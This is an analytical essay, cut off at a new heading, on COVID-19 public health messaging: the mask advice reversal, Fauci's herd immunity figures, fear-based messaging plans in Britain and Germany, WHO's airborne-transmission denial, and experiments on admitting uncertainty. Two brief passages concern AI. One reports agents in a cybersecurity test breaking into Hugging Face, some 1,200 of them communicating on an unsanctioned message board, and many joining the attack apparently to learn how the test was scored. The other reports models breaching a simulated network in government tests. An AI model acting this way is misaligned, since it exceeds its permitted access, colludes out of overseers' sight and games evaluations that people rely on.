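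Experts and governments tend to agree once there is evidence that nobody can dispute, such as crowded hospitals. In this epidemic, that evidence appeared weeks after the infections. By the time nearly everyone accepted the need to act, infections had multiplied several times over and the milder measures were no longer enough. Waiting still appealed to officials, because an official who moves with everyone else has a defence if the decision turns out badly.

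People who warned early had to ask for sacrifices when there were few visible signs of an outbreak. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned that disruption to everyday life in the United States "might be severe". The country had about 60 known cases, most of them in people brought home from abroad. Share prices fell, and the next day the president called the risk "very low".

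New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, explained why a small number of cases was alarming. On 23 March, the day Britain locked down, she announced that New Zealand would do the same within 48 hours. "We currently have 102 cases," she said. "But so did Italy once." She said that cases would double every five days if the virus took hold, and that tens of thousands could die if it went unchecked.

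The two countries acted at almost the same time but at very different stages of their epidemics. Britain had reported 335 deaths and New Zealand none. By early June New Zealand had no known active cases and had recorded 22 deaths. Britain could not have counted on the same result, because New Zealand is remote, has a small population and had already closed its border to most foreigners.

New Zealand had so few deaths that a sceptic could ask whether it had needed a lockdown. This is known as the prevention paradox, in which a precaution that works removes the visible evidence that it was needed. Ardern had at least told the public beforehand what she expected to happen without a lockdown.

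The researcher Victoria Krakovna and the entrepreneur Matt Shumer had both compared AI with the early weeks of COVID-19 before July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In November, California sued OpenAI over its safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported, and in December Reuters relayed a report that the European Commission planned to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic. By early December, Congress was considering three major bills on advanced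 AI but had passed none, according to the publication *Transformer*. Whether this response is slow depends on what the break-in was an early example of. Epidemiologists could estimate a doubling time for COVID-19 from a few weeks of data, but nobody has one for incidents like this, so officials cannot work out how much harm another year's delay would do.

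## Masks and herd immunity: shaping the message to steer behaviour

Strategic messaging means choosing what to say for its effect on behaviour rather than to report what the speaker believes. The usual examples from the pandemic are two American episodes involving Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and was the best-known scientist in the US response. The evidence that he deliberately misled anyone about masks is weak, but he partly admitted to doing so about herd immunity.

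### The mask advice and its reversal

On 29 February 2020 Jerome Adams, the US surgeon general, tweeted, "Seriously people- STOP BUYING MASKS!" He wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus", but that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them. 10News reported the tweet along with the CDC's advice at the time, which reserved masks for health workers, people with symptoms and those looking after the sick.

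The two halves of the tweet seem inconsistent, because if masks do not stop people from catching the virus, it is not obvious why nurses need them. Adams did not explain that masks are more useful to nurses, who spend hours close to infected patients and are trained to wear tightly fitting ones.

Fauci said much the same on *60 Minutes* in early March. Snopes' *Did Anthony Fauci Say People No Longer Need to Wear Masks?* quotes him saying that Americans "should not be walking around with masks" and should think of the health workers and sick people who needed them.

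On 3 April the CDC reversed its advice and recommended masks in public places where people could not easily keep their distance. Officials said they now had clearer evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus. The CDC recommended cloth coverings, which left surgical and higher-grade N95 masks for hospitals.

In June, Fauci explained the earlier advice to TheStreet, a financial news site, saying that public health experts had been concerned because protective equipment was "in very short supply", as quoted by Business Insider. In an NPR interview on 1 July, also carried by Michigan Public (2020), he said the mixed message had been "well meant to allow masks to be available for health workers" but had been "detrimental".

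### A deliberate untruth or a change of mind?

Many people took these explanations as an admission that officials had believed masks would protect the public and denied it to save the supply. Officials may instead have doubted the value of masks for healthy people, then changed their minds as evidence grew that people without symptoms were spreading the virus.

A private email supports the second reading. On 5 February 2020 Fauci told Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary who had asked him for advice before travelling, that masks were "really for infected people", to stop them from infecting others. He said a drugstore mask might give her "some slight benefit" against droplets but would not keep the virus out, and he advised her not to wear one. Misleading one acquaintance could not have protected the nation's supply of masks, so he presumably believed this. When journalists obtained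 his emails in 2021, a widely shared Instagram post used this one as proof that "everyone was lied to". Kertscher (2021) rated the post false in *A social media post using old Fauci email*.

The email also shows how the advice could change even if nobody found that masks filtered better than expected. If masks are for infected people, and infected people can usually tell they are ill, then only people who feel ill need masks. Once people learn that many of the infected feel well, nobody can be sure they are uninfected, so the same premise leads to masks for everyone.

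Fauci gave Congress three reasons for the early advice when he testified in January 2024 (House Oversight Committee, *Fauci Part 2 Transcript*, 2024). Masks were scarce, there was no good evidence that they worked outside hospitals, and officials "did not fully appreciate" how much people without symptoms were spreading the virus. He had given the last reason publicly long before. Romper's *Dr. Fauci Says His Initial Stance On Face Masks* reports that he told ABC News that 40–45% of infections caused no symptoms and that this had changed his advice.

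Fauci's testimony was less convincing when a committee lawyer asked about his email to Burwell. The lawyer pointed out that neither the weave of a drugstore mask nor the size of the virus had changed during the pandemic. Fauci replied that he had meant such masks fit loosely and leave gaps at the sides, but he had told Burwell that the virus was small enough to pass through the material. He gave a better answer when he said later studies had found that cloth or surgical masks gave some protection and N95s gave much more.

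Kertscher writes that researchers did not know about symptomless spread in early February. However, on 31 January Fauci had told reporters that a case report from Germany left no doubt that it was happening. Within days it turned out that the woman in that case had probably had mild symptoms. Symptomless spread was therefore a serious possibility, but not an established fact, when officials advised against masks.

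The record does not support the claim that Fauci said the opposite of what he believed, but it does show that the official advice overstated the evidence. There was no good evidence that masks worked outside hospitals, but nobody had the evidence to say they were "NOT effective" either. WHO made a similar mistake that spring when it firmly denied that the virus was airborne. The mask shortage probably made officials less careful about the difference between unproven and ineffective, because the stronger wording was more useful for discouraging people from buying masks.

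No one hid the shortage either. Adams mentioned it in the tweet itself. Fauci's explanations in the summer did damage because they made the doubts about masks' effectiveness sound like a pretext. No comparable private record for Adams has come up in the public debate over the emails. Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?* (2020) says that by April he had changed his view in line with the CDC.

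### Did the reversal cost the CDC trust?

A direct test would have been to ask the same people, shortly before and shortly after 3 April, how much they trusted the CDC. The closest studies are less direct.

*Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic* compared American tweets about masks before and after two changes in the guidance, using other tweets about COVID-19 as a control. After the April 2020 recommendation, the share of mask tweets that were negative rose by about half a percentage point, and words associated with trust became less common. After the CDC relaxed its guidance in May 2021, the negative share rose by 3.4 points. The first rise is small, and the drop in trust words may reflect feelings about neighbours or shops rather than the CDC.

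Laurent-Simpson (2023), in *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities*, studied comments posted on the CDC's Facebook page in April 2020, when the agency went from advising against masks to recommending them. Commenters judged the advice against their own research. Those who had concluded that masks worked distrusted the CDC for its earlier advice, and those who had concluded the opposite distrusted it for the new advice. Their distrust held steady or grew whatever the CDC advised. People who comment on an agency's Facebook page are not typical of the public, but the finding suggests that some of these commenters would have distrusted the CDC even if it had never changed its advice.

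Some Europeans were confused as well. *The Social Meanings of Artifacts* draws on interviews in Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland and German-speaking Switzerland. In April 2020 many participants were unsure whether masks worked, and some stayed sceptical after their governments recommended them. Irish and Swiss participants in particular complained that officials had not been clear.

None of this separates the effect of changing the advice from the effect of having been too confident at first. Experiments that vary the two independently are better suited to that.

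### The herd immunity threshold

A population has herd immunity when so many people are immune that an outbreak shrinks by itself. The threshold depends on R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune, that share of the contacts who would have caught the virus does not, so each case leads to R0 × (1 − *v*) new ones. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below one, which requires

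*v* > 1 − 1/R0

The herd immunity threshold is 60% at an R0 of 2.5, a common early estimate for COVID-19, and 80% at an R0 of 5. More people need to be vaccinated if the vaccine protects only some recipients. If it blocks infection in 95% of people, the share to vaccinate is the threshold divided by 0.95, or 63% and 84% in these two cases.

The formula assumes that people mix evenly and that immunity lasts. It is also hard to use in reverse, because a modest increase in the threshold implies a large increase in how contagious the virus is. The last column below gives the R0 at which the formula would produce each of Fauci's figures, assuming vaccines work perfectly.

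| When Fauci gave the figure | Threshold | Implied R0 |
|---|---|---|
| When polls had about half of Americans willing to be vaccinated | 70–75% | 3.3–4 |
| 15 December 2020 | 75–85% | 4–6.7 |
| 27 December 2020 | 70–85% | 3.3–6.7 |

The December figures come from Governing (2020) and an interview on CNN's *State of the Union* (2020). In the interview, the presenter, Dana Bash, read out what Fauci had just told the *New York Times* about why he raised his estimate of the herd immunity threshold. He had said 70–75% when polls suggested that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer surveys put that share at 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit", and went to 80–85%. Bash added that he had told the paper the true threshold might be as high as 90%.

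Bash asked why Fauci had not been straight with people. He answered that these were "pure estimates". To explain the 85% figure, he said that measles begins to break through when fewer than 90% of people are vaccinated, and that COVID-19 was not nearly as contagious, so the threshold should be "a little bit less". Bash asked again whether he had based the figure on polls. "No, I mean, it's a bit of that," he said, adding that he used such discussions to encourage people to get vaccinated.

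The comparison with measles does not justify his figure of 85%. A virus much less contagious than measles could easily have a threshold of 60% or 70%. By the formula, a threshold of 85% requires an R0 of almost 7, well above the estimates for the original virus, or a little over 5 if the vaccine is imperfect.

A blog post published by PLOS, the scientific publisher, defended Fauci on different grounds. It argued that he was not being evasive when he raised his figure, because new variants spread more easily and a higher R0 means a higher herd immunity threshold. The mathematics is right, but Fauci gave different reasons. Britain had announced the Alpha variant only one day before he gave the figure of 75–85%, and when he explained the increase to Bash, he talked about measles and polls. He discussed the variants only later, when she asked about them, and said that American scientists were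 still studying them.

Each figure Fauci gave was defensible, because the uncertainty was wide enough to cover all of them, and he admitted on CNN that nobody really knew. But he let opinion polls influence which part of the range he mentioned, which made this strategic messaging. People who heard the number go up would naturally have assumed that scientists had learned something about the virus. He could have said "somewhere between 60% and 90%, and the more people are vaccinated the better" from the beginning.

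Herd immunity turned out to be a doubtful goal. The Harvard Gazette (2020) reported Fauci's hope that vaccinating 75–80% of Americans by mid-2021 could bring life close to normal by the end of that year. In March 2022, he and two colleagues wrote that classical herd immunity against the virus might not be attainable (NIAID, *NIH Experts Discuss Controlling COVID-19 in Commentary on Herd Immunity*, 2022), though they still expected vaccines and other measures to let most daily activities resume.

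### Frightening people who were not frightened enough

In the same month that American officials were discouraging masks, advisers in Britain and Germany worried that people were too calm. The UK government's *Options for increasing adherence to social distancing measures, 22 March 2020* (2020), written by SPI-B, the behavioural subgroup of SAGE, listed ten options for encouraging social distancing. One was to increase "the perceived level of personal threat", the proposal to which Wood and colleagues object. The paper recommended "hard-hitting emotional messaging" for the complacent, and added that such messages work only if they also tell people how they can reduce the threat.

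Adherence was a real problem. A companion paper that the inquiry published as evidence (SPI-B, 2025) reported that 37–54% of the people the government had asked to shield themselves were still seeing friends or relatives from other households, though it warned that the data "were not ideal".

However, SPI-B suspected that some people felt safe because of "the low death rate in their demographic group". For a healthy 25-year-old, that belief was accurate. They might well have underestimated the danger of infecting somebody else, a point SPI-B made separately under the heading of responsibility to others.

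SPI-B also rated every option for acceptability, practicability, effectiveness, affordability, side effects and fairness. Raising people's sense of personal threat got the same ratings as raising their sense of responsibility to others on everything except side effects, which were rated "could be negative" for threat and "positive" for responsibility. The ratings therefore gave no reason to prefer fear. The best defence of using it is that different people respond to different appeals, and that several used together do more than any one alone. None of the six criteria covered whether the message would leave people with an accurate idea of their risk.

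Ten days later, SPI-B's *Easing restrictions on activity and social distancing* (2020) described adherence as high. Britain had gone into lockdown in the meantime, so the high adherence cannot show whether frightening people helped or was unnecessary.

In March 2020, Germany's interior ministry commissioned a much blunter confidential strategy paper. It mainly proposed mass testing and isolation on the South Korean model, but it also recommended describing the worst case to achieve a "desired shock effect". It suggested telling people that hospitals would turn away the seriously ill, who would die at home struggling for breath, and noted that suffocation is a primal fear. It also suggested describing children who infect a parent, watch the parent die, and blame themselves for not washing their hands after playing. The paper advised against centring communication on the fatality rate, because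 the percentage sounds small and people assume it concerns the old.

The paper leaked within weeks, and the ministry then published it. It was advice from outside experts and officials, not a campaign. Hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed, so what it described could have happened. But very few parents of young children were likely to die of COVID-19, so picturing that family would have given people a less accurate idea of the risk than knowing the fatality rate for each age group.

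### The argument for strategic messaging, premise by premise

An official who considers shading the truth in an emergency can make a serious case for it. If hospitals run out of masks, nurses and patients die. Against that, a slightly overconfident tweet looks like a small wrong. The case depends on four premises, which fit into a rule like the one for precautions:

*w* × *G* > *d* × *T*

Here *w* is the chance that the message changes behaviour as intended, *G* is what it gains over the best honest message, *d* is the chance that people find out, and *T* is the harm from losing their trust. If the message has an even chance of working and people are 80% likely to find out, the gain has to be at least 1.6 times the harm. These figures are invented, but they show why the premises have to be judged together.

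Officials had good reason to worry about hoarding. According to CBS News' *Amid Growing Coronavirus Concerns*, the surgeon general wrote his tweet in response to shortages that had begun as people stocked up. But people were buying masks even though the official advice was not to, so the advice had not prevented hoarding. Buying a mask before they sell out is also sensible for each buyer, so it is not a sign of panic. Shops can limit purchases, and governments can reserve stock for hospitals. The cloth masks that the CDC recommended in April eased the conflict between public and hospital demand without misleading anyone, since making one at home doesn't reduce a hospital's supply. Officials could have suggested them in February, with a warning that the evidence was thin.

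Officials also made opposite assumptions about the public. Some thought people were too excitable to be told that masks might help, but a few weeks later the British and German advisers thought people were too complacent to be told an accurate fatality rate.

Nobody has shown that mask sales fell because of the tweet, or that more people got vaccinated because Fauci raised his herd immunity threshold. It is also unclear whether a higher threshold encourages or discourages vaccination. Some people may feel that their own vaccination matters more, while others may decide that the country will never reach it.

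A message can also keep circulating after the official advice has changed. Clips of Adams advising against masks went viral in April and May 2020, after he had begun to recommend them, and people shared the *60 Minutes* interview as if it were new.

These cases are evidence against the argument that deception will not be found out, because it came out quickly. Fauci explained his herd immunity figures to a newspaper within weeks of raising them. The German paper leaked, the British one is on a government website, and freedom of information requests produced thousands of pages of Fauci's emails. But successful deceptions would not be among the cases we know about, and even Sandman accepts that health agencies' small dishonesties did not backfire before COVID-19. A pandemic is different because so many journalists, opponents and lawyers go through the record afterwards. The mask emails also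 show that once people expect to find a lie, they can read one into a document that is evidence against it.

Shaping a message to steer behaviour assumes that the gain will outweigh the lost credibility. This premise is the hardest to test because nobody measured the gain, but there is experimental evidence on the loss. In *Paternalistic Lies* (2018), Matthew Lupoli, Emma Levine and Adam Greenberg ran seven studies with 2,260 participants. They compared lies that plainly benefited the listener with paternalistic lies, in which the liar had to guess what the listener would prefer, such as a smaller prize soon or a larger one later. Participants appreciated the first kind but judged paternalistic liars harshly. They doubted the liars' good intentions, felt that the lie had taken away their choice, and thought the liars had guessed their preferences wrongly. They objected even when the lie got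 them the outcome they wanted. Explaining that the lie was well meant reduced the damage somewhat but did not undo it.

Lupoli and colleagues studied lies told by individuals when little was at stake, not by governments in an emergency, and people may be more forgiving when lives depend on the result. The studies also fit the American herd immunity episode better than the mask episode. Fauci nudged the herd immunity figure partly for the benefit of the people he was addressing. If the mask advice was a lie, it was told to protect health workers, and listeners might have been safer with a mask. They would presumably resent such a lie at least as much as one told for their own good. Fauci himself said in July 2020 that the mixed message had hurt the later effort to get people to wear masks.

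He told Congress in 2024 that public health officials should give decision-makers information and let them weigh it against everything else. He was talking about presidents and school closures, but people also decide whether to buy a mask or get vaccinated. Officials who use strategic messaging do part of the weighing for them without telling them. Of the four premises, only the worry about hoarding has much support in these cases, and officials had honest ways to deal with it.

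Openly withholding information is different from misstating it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, saying that each company's researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when, and said they were not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines. They clearly wanted to influence behaviour, since they urged everyone to move to newer standards faster. Their readers were also nervous. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets. But readers know that something is missing and roughly what it is, so the companies could publish the methods later without contradicting themselves. Adams could have done something similar by saying that he was unsure whether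 masks protected the public and was asking people to leave them for nurses. The companies' assurance that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" is riskier, because outsiders cannot check it without the withheld details.

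## Airborne spread: a firm denial that proved wrong

On 28 March 2020 WHO posted on Twitter, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." In the attached graphic, *FACT CHECK* (2020), WHO said that the virus spreads mainly in droplets "too heavy to hang in the air". The denial was wrong, and WHO did not clearly correct it until December 2021. Unlike Fauci's figures for herd immunity, it seems to have matched what WHO's advisers believed. Their mistake was to state as fact a claim they had little evidence for.

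### Droplets and aerosols

People give off particles of fluid when they breathe, talk, cough or sneeze. The largest, called droplets, fall within a metre or two and infect people by landing in their eyes, nose or mouth. The smaller ones, called aerosols, float, and people breathe them in. In still air, a particle's falling speed rises roughly with the square of its diameter. A particle 100 microns across (a tenth of a millimetre) takes about six seconds to fall from mouth height, while one of 5 microns takes about half an hour.

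The precautions depend on whether droplets or aerosols matter more. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos, 2021) lists the precautions for each. Against droplets, people should keep their distance, clean surfaces and put up plastic screens. Against aerosols, they should ventilate and filter the air, spend less time in crowded rooms and wear masks that fit well. Hospital staff need respirators (masks that seal against the face) only for a few procedures, such as putting a tube down a patient's throat, if droplets are the main danger, but for much more of their work if aerosols are.

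Keeping a distance helps against both droplets and aerosols, because exhaled aerosols are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out. WHO's advice was therefore still useful, but because distance helps in both cases, it was hard to tell how the virus was spreading.

### From denial to correction

WHO's revised scientific brief, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), came out the day after the post and was more careful. It noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had reported no airborne spread. It discounted a laboratory experiment in which the virus lasted up to three hours in aerosols, because the aerosols came from a machine that did not mimic a coughing patient. But it called for further studies and acknowledged that the American and European disease control agencies already recommended airborne precautions for anyone caring for COVID-19 patients.

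Others then relied on WHO to correct claims that were closer to the truth than its own. In April 2020 President Rodrigo Duterte told Filipinos to stay at home because the virus was in the air. Fact-checkers at Vera Files replied that his claim needed context, citing WHO's view that airborne spread might be possible only during certain medical procedures.

In July Lidia Morawska, an air-quality scientist in Brisbane, and Donald Milton, a public health researcher at the University of Maryland, published an appeal to take airborne spread seriously, and 239 scientists in 32 countries backed it. WHO responded that the evidence was unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage.

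The official position then changed in small steps, which Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) trace in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | WHO concedes that airborne spread is possible but considers it unlikely. |
| September 2020 | CDC accepts airborne spread on its website, then removes the text three days later. |
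| November 2020 | WHO begins to promote ventilation without explaining why. |
| 30 April 2021 | WHO states that spread through aerosols is important, but avoids the word "airborne". |
| 7 May 2021 | CDC acknowledges that inhaling aerosols is an important route. |
| December 2021 | WHO updates a web page to state clearly that airborne spread matters at both short and long range. |

Neither agency publicized these changes with press conferences or large campaigns, so many people had no reason to think the advice they remembered was out of date. Jimenez and colleagues blame the old advice for wasted effort, including billions of dollars spent on plastic screens in schools that could have opened their windows.

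### The droplet doctrine

For most of history, doctors blamed epidemics on bad air. Nineteenth-century researchers discredited this theory by showing that cholera spreads through water and malaria through mosquitoes. Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, went further in a 1910 book. He observed that people mostly catch infections from others close to them, and concluded that infections spread through touch and visible spray. He saw no evidence that air played much part in most common diseases, so he proposed discarding the idea that it did.

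Chapin seems to have believed his theory, but he also had a practical motive, because it made his job easier. He had found that people would not learn to guard against infection by touch as long as they were "firmly convinced that the air is the chief vehicle".

Both theories predict more infections at close range, so his argument gives little reason to prefer either. Alexander Langmuir, who ran the CDC's epidemiology branch from 1949 to 1969, made the same mistake. He and his collaborators reduced crowding in military barracks, found less illness, and counted this as support for droplets. But moving the beds apart would also have diluted the aerosols each soldier breathed in.

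Scientists who suspected airborne spread had to meet a much higher standard of proof. In a study published in 1962, researchers showed that tuberculosis was airborne by piping air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month became infected, while none did in a control group that breathed the same air treated with ultraviolet light. Measles and chickenpox were not generally accepted as airborne until the 1980s. Nobody had asked for comparable proof of droplet infection, and a review published as the pandemic began found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route for any disease.

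An error about particle size made things worse. WHO's March 2020 brief put the boundary between droplets and airborne particles at 5 microns, but the boundary between particles that fall quickly and those that float is closer to 100. Historians have traced the mistake to the 1960s, when experts apparently confused the size of particles that float with the size of those that can reach deep into the lungs, where tuberculosis takes hold. Anyone who used the 5-micron boundary would have assumed that many particles people can inhale fall to the floor.

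Jimenez and colleagues, who include Morawska, were parties to this dispute, so they are not neutral. Their account of the reasoning is convincing, but a doctrine the whole profession inherited cannot fully explain why WHO was slower than others. The CDC had inherited the same doctrine and was already recommending airborne precautions in hospitals in March 2020. Japan accepted airborne spread early, according to Greenhalgh and colleagues.

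One difference may have been WHO's choice of advisers. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes WHO's infection-control advisers as mostly hospital clinicians with expertise in areas such as wound care, where handwashing works well. They engaged little with the evidence from people who study how particles move through air.

### WHO's explanation and the shortage of respirators

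WHO has attributed the confusion largely to vocabulary. Its *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) points out that different disciplines used "airborne" and "aerosol" differently. Many infection-control specialists, for example, reserved "airborne" for diseases that spread over long distances. But the 2020 graphic also stated in ordinary words that the virus could not hang in the air, which would have misled even readers who had never heard the technical terms.

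The 2024 report dropped the size boundary. It uses "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of any size, and "airborne transmission" whenever someone inhales them, at any distance. By this definition, WHO's 2020 graphic contradicted itself, because below the denial it warned that people could catch COVID-19 by "breathing in the virus" within one metre of a patient. The experts who agreed on these terms, including Morawska and Milton, still disagreed on some of the science. WHO also put off changing its infection-control guidance until after more research.

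Another possible explanation is the shortage of respirators. If the virus was airborne, every nurse treating a COVID-19 patient needed one, and there were not enough. Jimenez and colleagues suspect that health organisations were reluctant to call the virus airborne because of the financial and legal consequences. This is plausible, but they cite no document in which WHO officials gave that reason.

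The CDC's guidance showed that an agency could deal with the respirator shortage without denying airborne spread. It recommended airborne precautions but accepted ordinary medical masks when respirators ran short, so hospital staff knew what protection they should have and why they might not get it. Milton told NPR (2020) that the CDC "has it exactly right".

In *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long*, Sandman (2022) attributes the delay partly to WHO's view that its job is to certify what most experts think, which tends to make it late when the science moves quickly. He also says that after the bird flu and swine flu alarms, WHO did not want to frighten people with the idea of a deadly virus drifting through the air. Finally, he thinks public health agencies are quicker to trust studies whose conclusions suit their policies, partly without noticing and partly on purpose.

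If he is right about the last point, this was not a purely honest error. The best evidence that WHO's experts were sincere is the brief of 29 March, in which they gave health professionals the same conclusion the public had heard, with more caveats. WHO's later conduct is harder to excuse, because by around April 2021 it had changed its mind but was reluctant to tell people. A senior WHO official told an interviewer around that time that the organisation was promoting ventilation because "this virus can be airborne", but that it avoided using the word "airborne".

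### What the UK inquiry found

Hallett published her third report, on the health services, in March 2026. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary* calls the initial British guidance on infection control "flawed" because it assumed that the virus spread by contact and did not properly consider airborne spread. Protective equipment was especially scarce at the start, and health workers sometimes put themselves and their families at risk by working in unsuitable gear, according to the inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026).

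A group of officials and clinicians called the IPC Cell wrote the guidance. According to minutes described in the BBC's *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told*, Colin Brown of Public Health England told colleagues at a December 2020 meeting that "our understanding of aerosol transmission has changed" and raised the idea of moving to respirators as a precaution. Others appear to have disagreed, and the main change came in January 2022. According to a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the group deleted the word "wholly" from a rule that had required respirators for infections spread "wholly" by the airborne route. The old wording had left out any disease that also spread in other ways.

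The inquiry also heard that the evidence for high-grade masks was weak, so stubbornness does not fully explain the delay. Someone could accept that a virus is airborne and still doubt that these masks protect staff better in practice.

Hallett (2026) recommends that guidance in a future pandemic cover "all plausible routes of transmission until sufficient evidence emerges to rule out specific routes". This reverses Chapin's rule, which was to disregard airborne spread until somebody proved that it mattered. She also wants the group that writes the guidance to include experts in how viruses spread, and to explain its reasoning. A campaign group, the Covid Airborne Transmission Alliance, had complained to the inquiry about the narrow expertise behind the old guidance. It welcomed the findings but thought the report too soft on those responsible, according to BOHS's *COVID-19 Inquiry Report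 Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*.

Following her rule could use up equipment that may be scarce, because it means protecting people against every plausible route. Someone also has to decide which routes are plausible. That should have been easy for COVID-19, since researchers had already linked the related SARS virus to airborne spread in hospitals and in a Hong Kong housing complex in 2003.

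### "No evidence of" and "evidence of no"

"There is no evidence of airborne spread" means that nobody has found any. How strongly that counts as evidence against airborne spread depends on how likely the search was to detect it if it were happening.

Suppose somebody thinks there is a probability *p* that the virus is airborne, and that the studies so far had a chance *d* of detecting this if it were true. If the studies find nothing, the probability should fall to

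*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*)

If the probability starts at 50%, a failed search lowers it to about 5% when the search had a 95% chance of finding something that was there, but only to 47% when it had a 10% chance.

In March 2020, investigators could easily have missed airborne spread even if it was happening. Contact tracers learn who was near whom, but they can't tell whether someone infected at a dinner table caught the virus from droplets or aerosols. Air sampling was also a poor test. According to Jimenez and colleagues, nobody had recovered live germs from the air even for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox, which everyone accepts are airborne.

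Five days before the famous post, WHO's regional director for South-East Asia had worded this correctly: "Airborne spread has not been reported for COVID-19." But the news site M3 India introduced the statement by saying that WHO had denied the virus could be airborne. Sandman's advice to proclaim uncertainty is meant to prevent this kind of misreading.

On the evidence of that day, WHO could have posted something like this:

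> COVID-19 seems to spread mainly between people close together. We are not yet sure how much it also spreads through the air. Keep your distance, wash your hands, and open a window when you share a room. This advice may change.

This message is short enough for a tweet. WHO was already recommending most of the precautions, and Milton was suggesting open windows that same month. The message would also have been much easier to update in July, when the 239 scientists wrote. Experiments would be needed to find out whether admitting uncertainty in this way would itself have somewhat reduced trust in WHO.

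Firm statements about what AI models cannot do can go out of date even faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In December, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest network, which no earlier model had solved, in every completed run. Anyone who had said "no model has solved this network" had been right at the time and could simply update the statement, but anyone who had said "AI cannot break into a hardened network" would have had to retract it. The results also don't show that these models can break into any company, because the simulated network had no active defenders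 and a setup error had given the models extra access.

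## Experiments on admitting uncertainty and changing advice

If WHO had said in March 2020 that it did not know how much the virus spread through the air, some people might have trusted it less at first, but fewer would have had reason to feel misled later. Researchers have measured both effects by randomly giving people different versions of the same message. On the whole, their results suggest that admitting uncertainty reduces trust in the speaker only slightly, especially if the speaker expresses it as a numerical range. If the facts then turn out differently, people who heard the admission lose less trust than people who heard a confident message, but they still lose some.

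Many of these studies report their results as an effect size called *d*:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. If *d* is 0.2, a random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there is no effect. If *d* is 0.5, the figure is about 64%. Most of the effects below are between zero and 0.5, so they are hard to see in individuals but could matter across a country.

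### Ranges and verbal hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth on the BBC News website, that tested whether admitting uncertainty immediately reduces trust. In the first, people read a figure for unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the best estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

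The table gives the combined results of the four online experiments. Each number is a *d* value comparing people who were told about the uncertainty with people who were not.

| Outcome | Best estimate with a range | Best estimate with a verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

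The verbal hedge probably reduced trust more than the range did because it conveyed more doubt. A range shows readers how far off the figure is likely to be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to guess. In the fourth experiment, people's sense of how uncertain the number was accounted for the whole effect on their trust in it. It is reasonable to trust a number less after learning that it is uncertain. A health agency should worry more about losing people's trust in the agency, and the range had no detectable effect on that.

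The size of the uncertainty had little effect. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range for some participants, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot" for others. Neither change clearly affected how uncertain people thought the number was. Smaller uncertainty led to slightly more trust than the original version did, but not significantly more than the largest. People may not have known whether a range was wide for an unemployment figure. If so, an official who quotes an artificially narrow range gains little and is more likely to be wrong.

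When a news article called a figure "estimated" or put "around" before it, readers did not find it more uncertain than a bare number. Officials who rely on such words may think they have warned readers about uncertainty when the readers haven't noticed. The format of a numeric range also affected trust. Readers trusted a fall in unemployment of "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" about as much as the bare figure, but "116,000 (±99,000)" lowered trust in the number by about a third of a standard deviation, although both formats give the same information.

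Van der Bles and colleagues also tested reactions to uncertainty about a politically contested figure, net migration from the European Union to Britain. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the number and the civil servants responsible for it less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

On the BBC's website, 1,531 people read a real article and answered questions about it. Some had read that the unemployment rate had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They found the figure slightly more uncertain (*d* = 0.19) than readers who saw it without a range, but they did not trust the number, the statisticians or the journalist any less. This is good evidence that ranges can convey uncertainty without reducing trust, even outside a survey, though the range was narrow and the statistic did not require readers to do anything.

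An average effect close to zero can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), an earlier review by the same group, describes older American research in which officials gave ranges for environmental health risks. Between 25% and 49% of participants saw the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An official who gives a range can therefore expect some angry replies even if the public as a whole does not mind.

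### When the first message turns out to be wrong

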